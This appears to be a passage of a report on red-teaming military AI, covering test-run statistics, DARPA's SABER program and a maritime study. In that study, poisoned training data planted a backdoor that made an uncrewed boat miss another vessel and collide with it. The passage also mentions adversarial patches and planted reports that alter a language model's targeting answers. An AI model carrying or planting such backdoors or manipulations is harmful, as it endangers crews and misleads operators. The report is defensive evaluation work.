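The reconnaissance unit cannot fly 120 tests every week. It can add footage from the red team's flights to the protected test set for new detectors, but the footage doesn't show how the drone would have moved with a new detector. The unit should therefore repeat the flights after a major change, such as a new camera or model architecture, and whenever the enemy introduces a new trick.

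### How many runs are enough

The plan gives 30 flights for each target. Suppose the drones find the painted truck in all 30. The true failure rate $p$ could still be well above zero. The formula for the detector's test pictures also gives the highest rate compatible with $n$ perfect runs, at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate the test cannot rule out |
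|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 30 perfect flights, the paint may therefore still work nearly one time in ten. One failure in the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%. The limit applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If the enemy moves its trucks only at dusk, only the ten dusk flights count and the limit is 26%.

The runs must also be independent. Thirty passes over the same truck on one afternoon share the same light, shadows and background, so they provide much less information than 30 flights on different days and over different ground.

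Small tests can also make it hard to show that an attack works. Suppose the drones find the ordinary truck in 24 of 30 flights and the painted one in 18. The success rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the difference could be due to chance. With four times as many flights and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 31. A report on the smaller test should give the interval and describe the effect as uncertain, because readers might take "no significant effect" to mean that the attack doesn't work.

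Repeating the test runs, however many times, doesn't show how the system would handle attacks that the team didn't try. The calculation treats failures as random, but an enemy looks for whatever makes the system fail. The unit should keep some flights free for the red team to improvise, and report their results separately from those of the planned flights.

### A British red team at sea

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) tested the AI on Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates for experiments with the Royal Navy. A person on shore normally steers it by satellite link. If the link fails, the boat continues its mission but stops if a detector finds an object in the front camera's view.

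The team worked in a laboratory, in the waters off Plymouth and during a NATO exercise in Portugal. For dangerous tests, it put the same AI model on a much smaller boat, and a person always controlled the throttle. This made collisions less harmful, but a small boat moves differently and its sensors may be at a different height above the water.

In the most serious test, the researchers altered the training data to plant a backdoor. The boat appeared to behave normally until the trigger came into view, then failed to recognize another vessel and hit it. The position of the sun affected the result, and salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both normal detection and the attack. A laboratory test with clean pictures would not have shown these effects.

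Walter and colleagues also considered which attacks an enemy would be likely to use. They judged changes to the digital camera feed unlikely, because someone with that much access could probably take over the boat's computer more easily. They considered a physical patch one of the most likely attacks, but their example patch was added digitally to a picture, so it is weaker evidence than the collision.

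Their procedure goes further than SABER's because it ends with recommended fixes and a retest to see whether they work. They tried one defense, a network that looks for poisoned training pictures. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. But the publication leaves out the retesting stage, so it doesn't show that the boat became safer. It also doesn't give the number of runs or the failure rates, so it shows that a collision is possible but not how often one would occur.

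### The limits of SABER

SABER excludes generative models, such as the one behind the reconnaissance unit's assistant. The choice was reasonable in 2025. Bastian points out in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry red teams were already concentrating on language models and neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems.

But language models have since become part of those systems. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), US forces at an exercise in Morocco used the Maven system to help choose targets, and operators queried its data through Anthropic's Claude. An officer said that one decision took three minutes, down from two or three hours five years earlier. A red team that tested only Maven's image detectors would miss a planted report that changed Claude's answer.

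In a separate Pentagon exercise in autumn 2024, more than 200 clinicians and analysts compared three language models and recorded over 800 potential biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They tested the models for summarizing clinical notes and as a medical advice chatbot, Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The people who would use such tools are well placed to notice a dangerous summary. But it is hard to judge risk from 800 findings without knowing the number of attempts, a figure that was reported for Gray Swan's competition.

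SABER also does not develop defenses or make the tested systems more robust, although DARPA says that the red team will share feedback with the blue team. The program can therefore succeed even if a vehicle is as easy to slow down at the end as it was at the start. The unit should make a named person responsible for each weakness its own red team finds, and close the case only after a new test.

Secrecy limits who can learn from the results. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve every publication. The intended recipients include the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command. This secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help an enemy repeat it. But allies and civilian operators may use similar detectors and will learn little from a classified report. DARPA could publish how it chose the conditions,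 how many runs it made and how often the monitors and supervisors noticed an attack, without releasing the patterns or intrusion methods.
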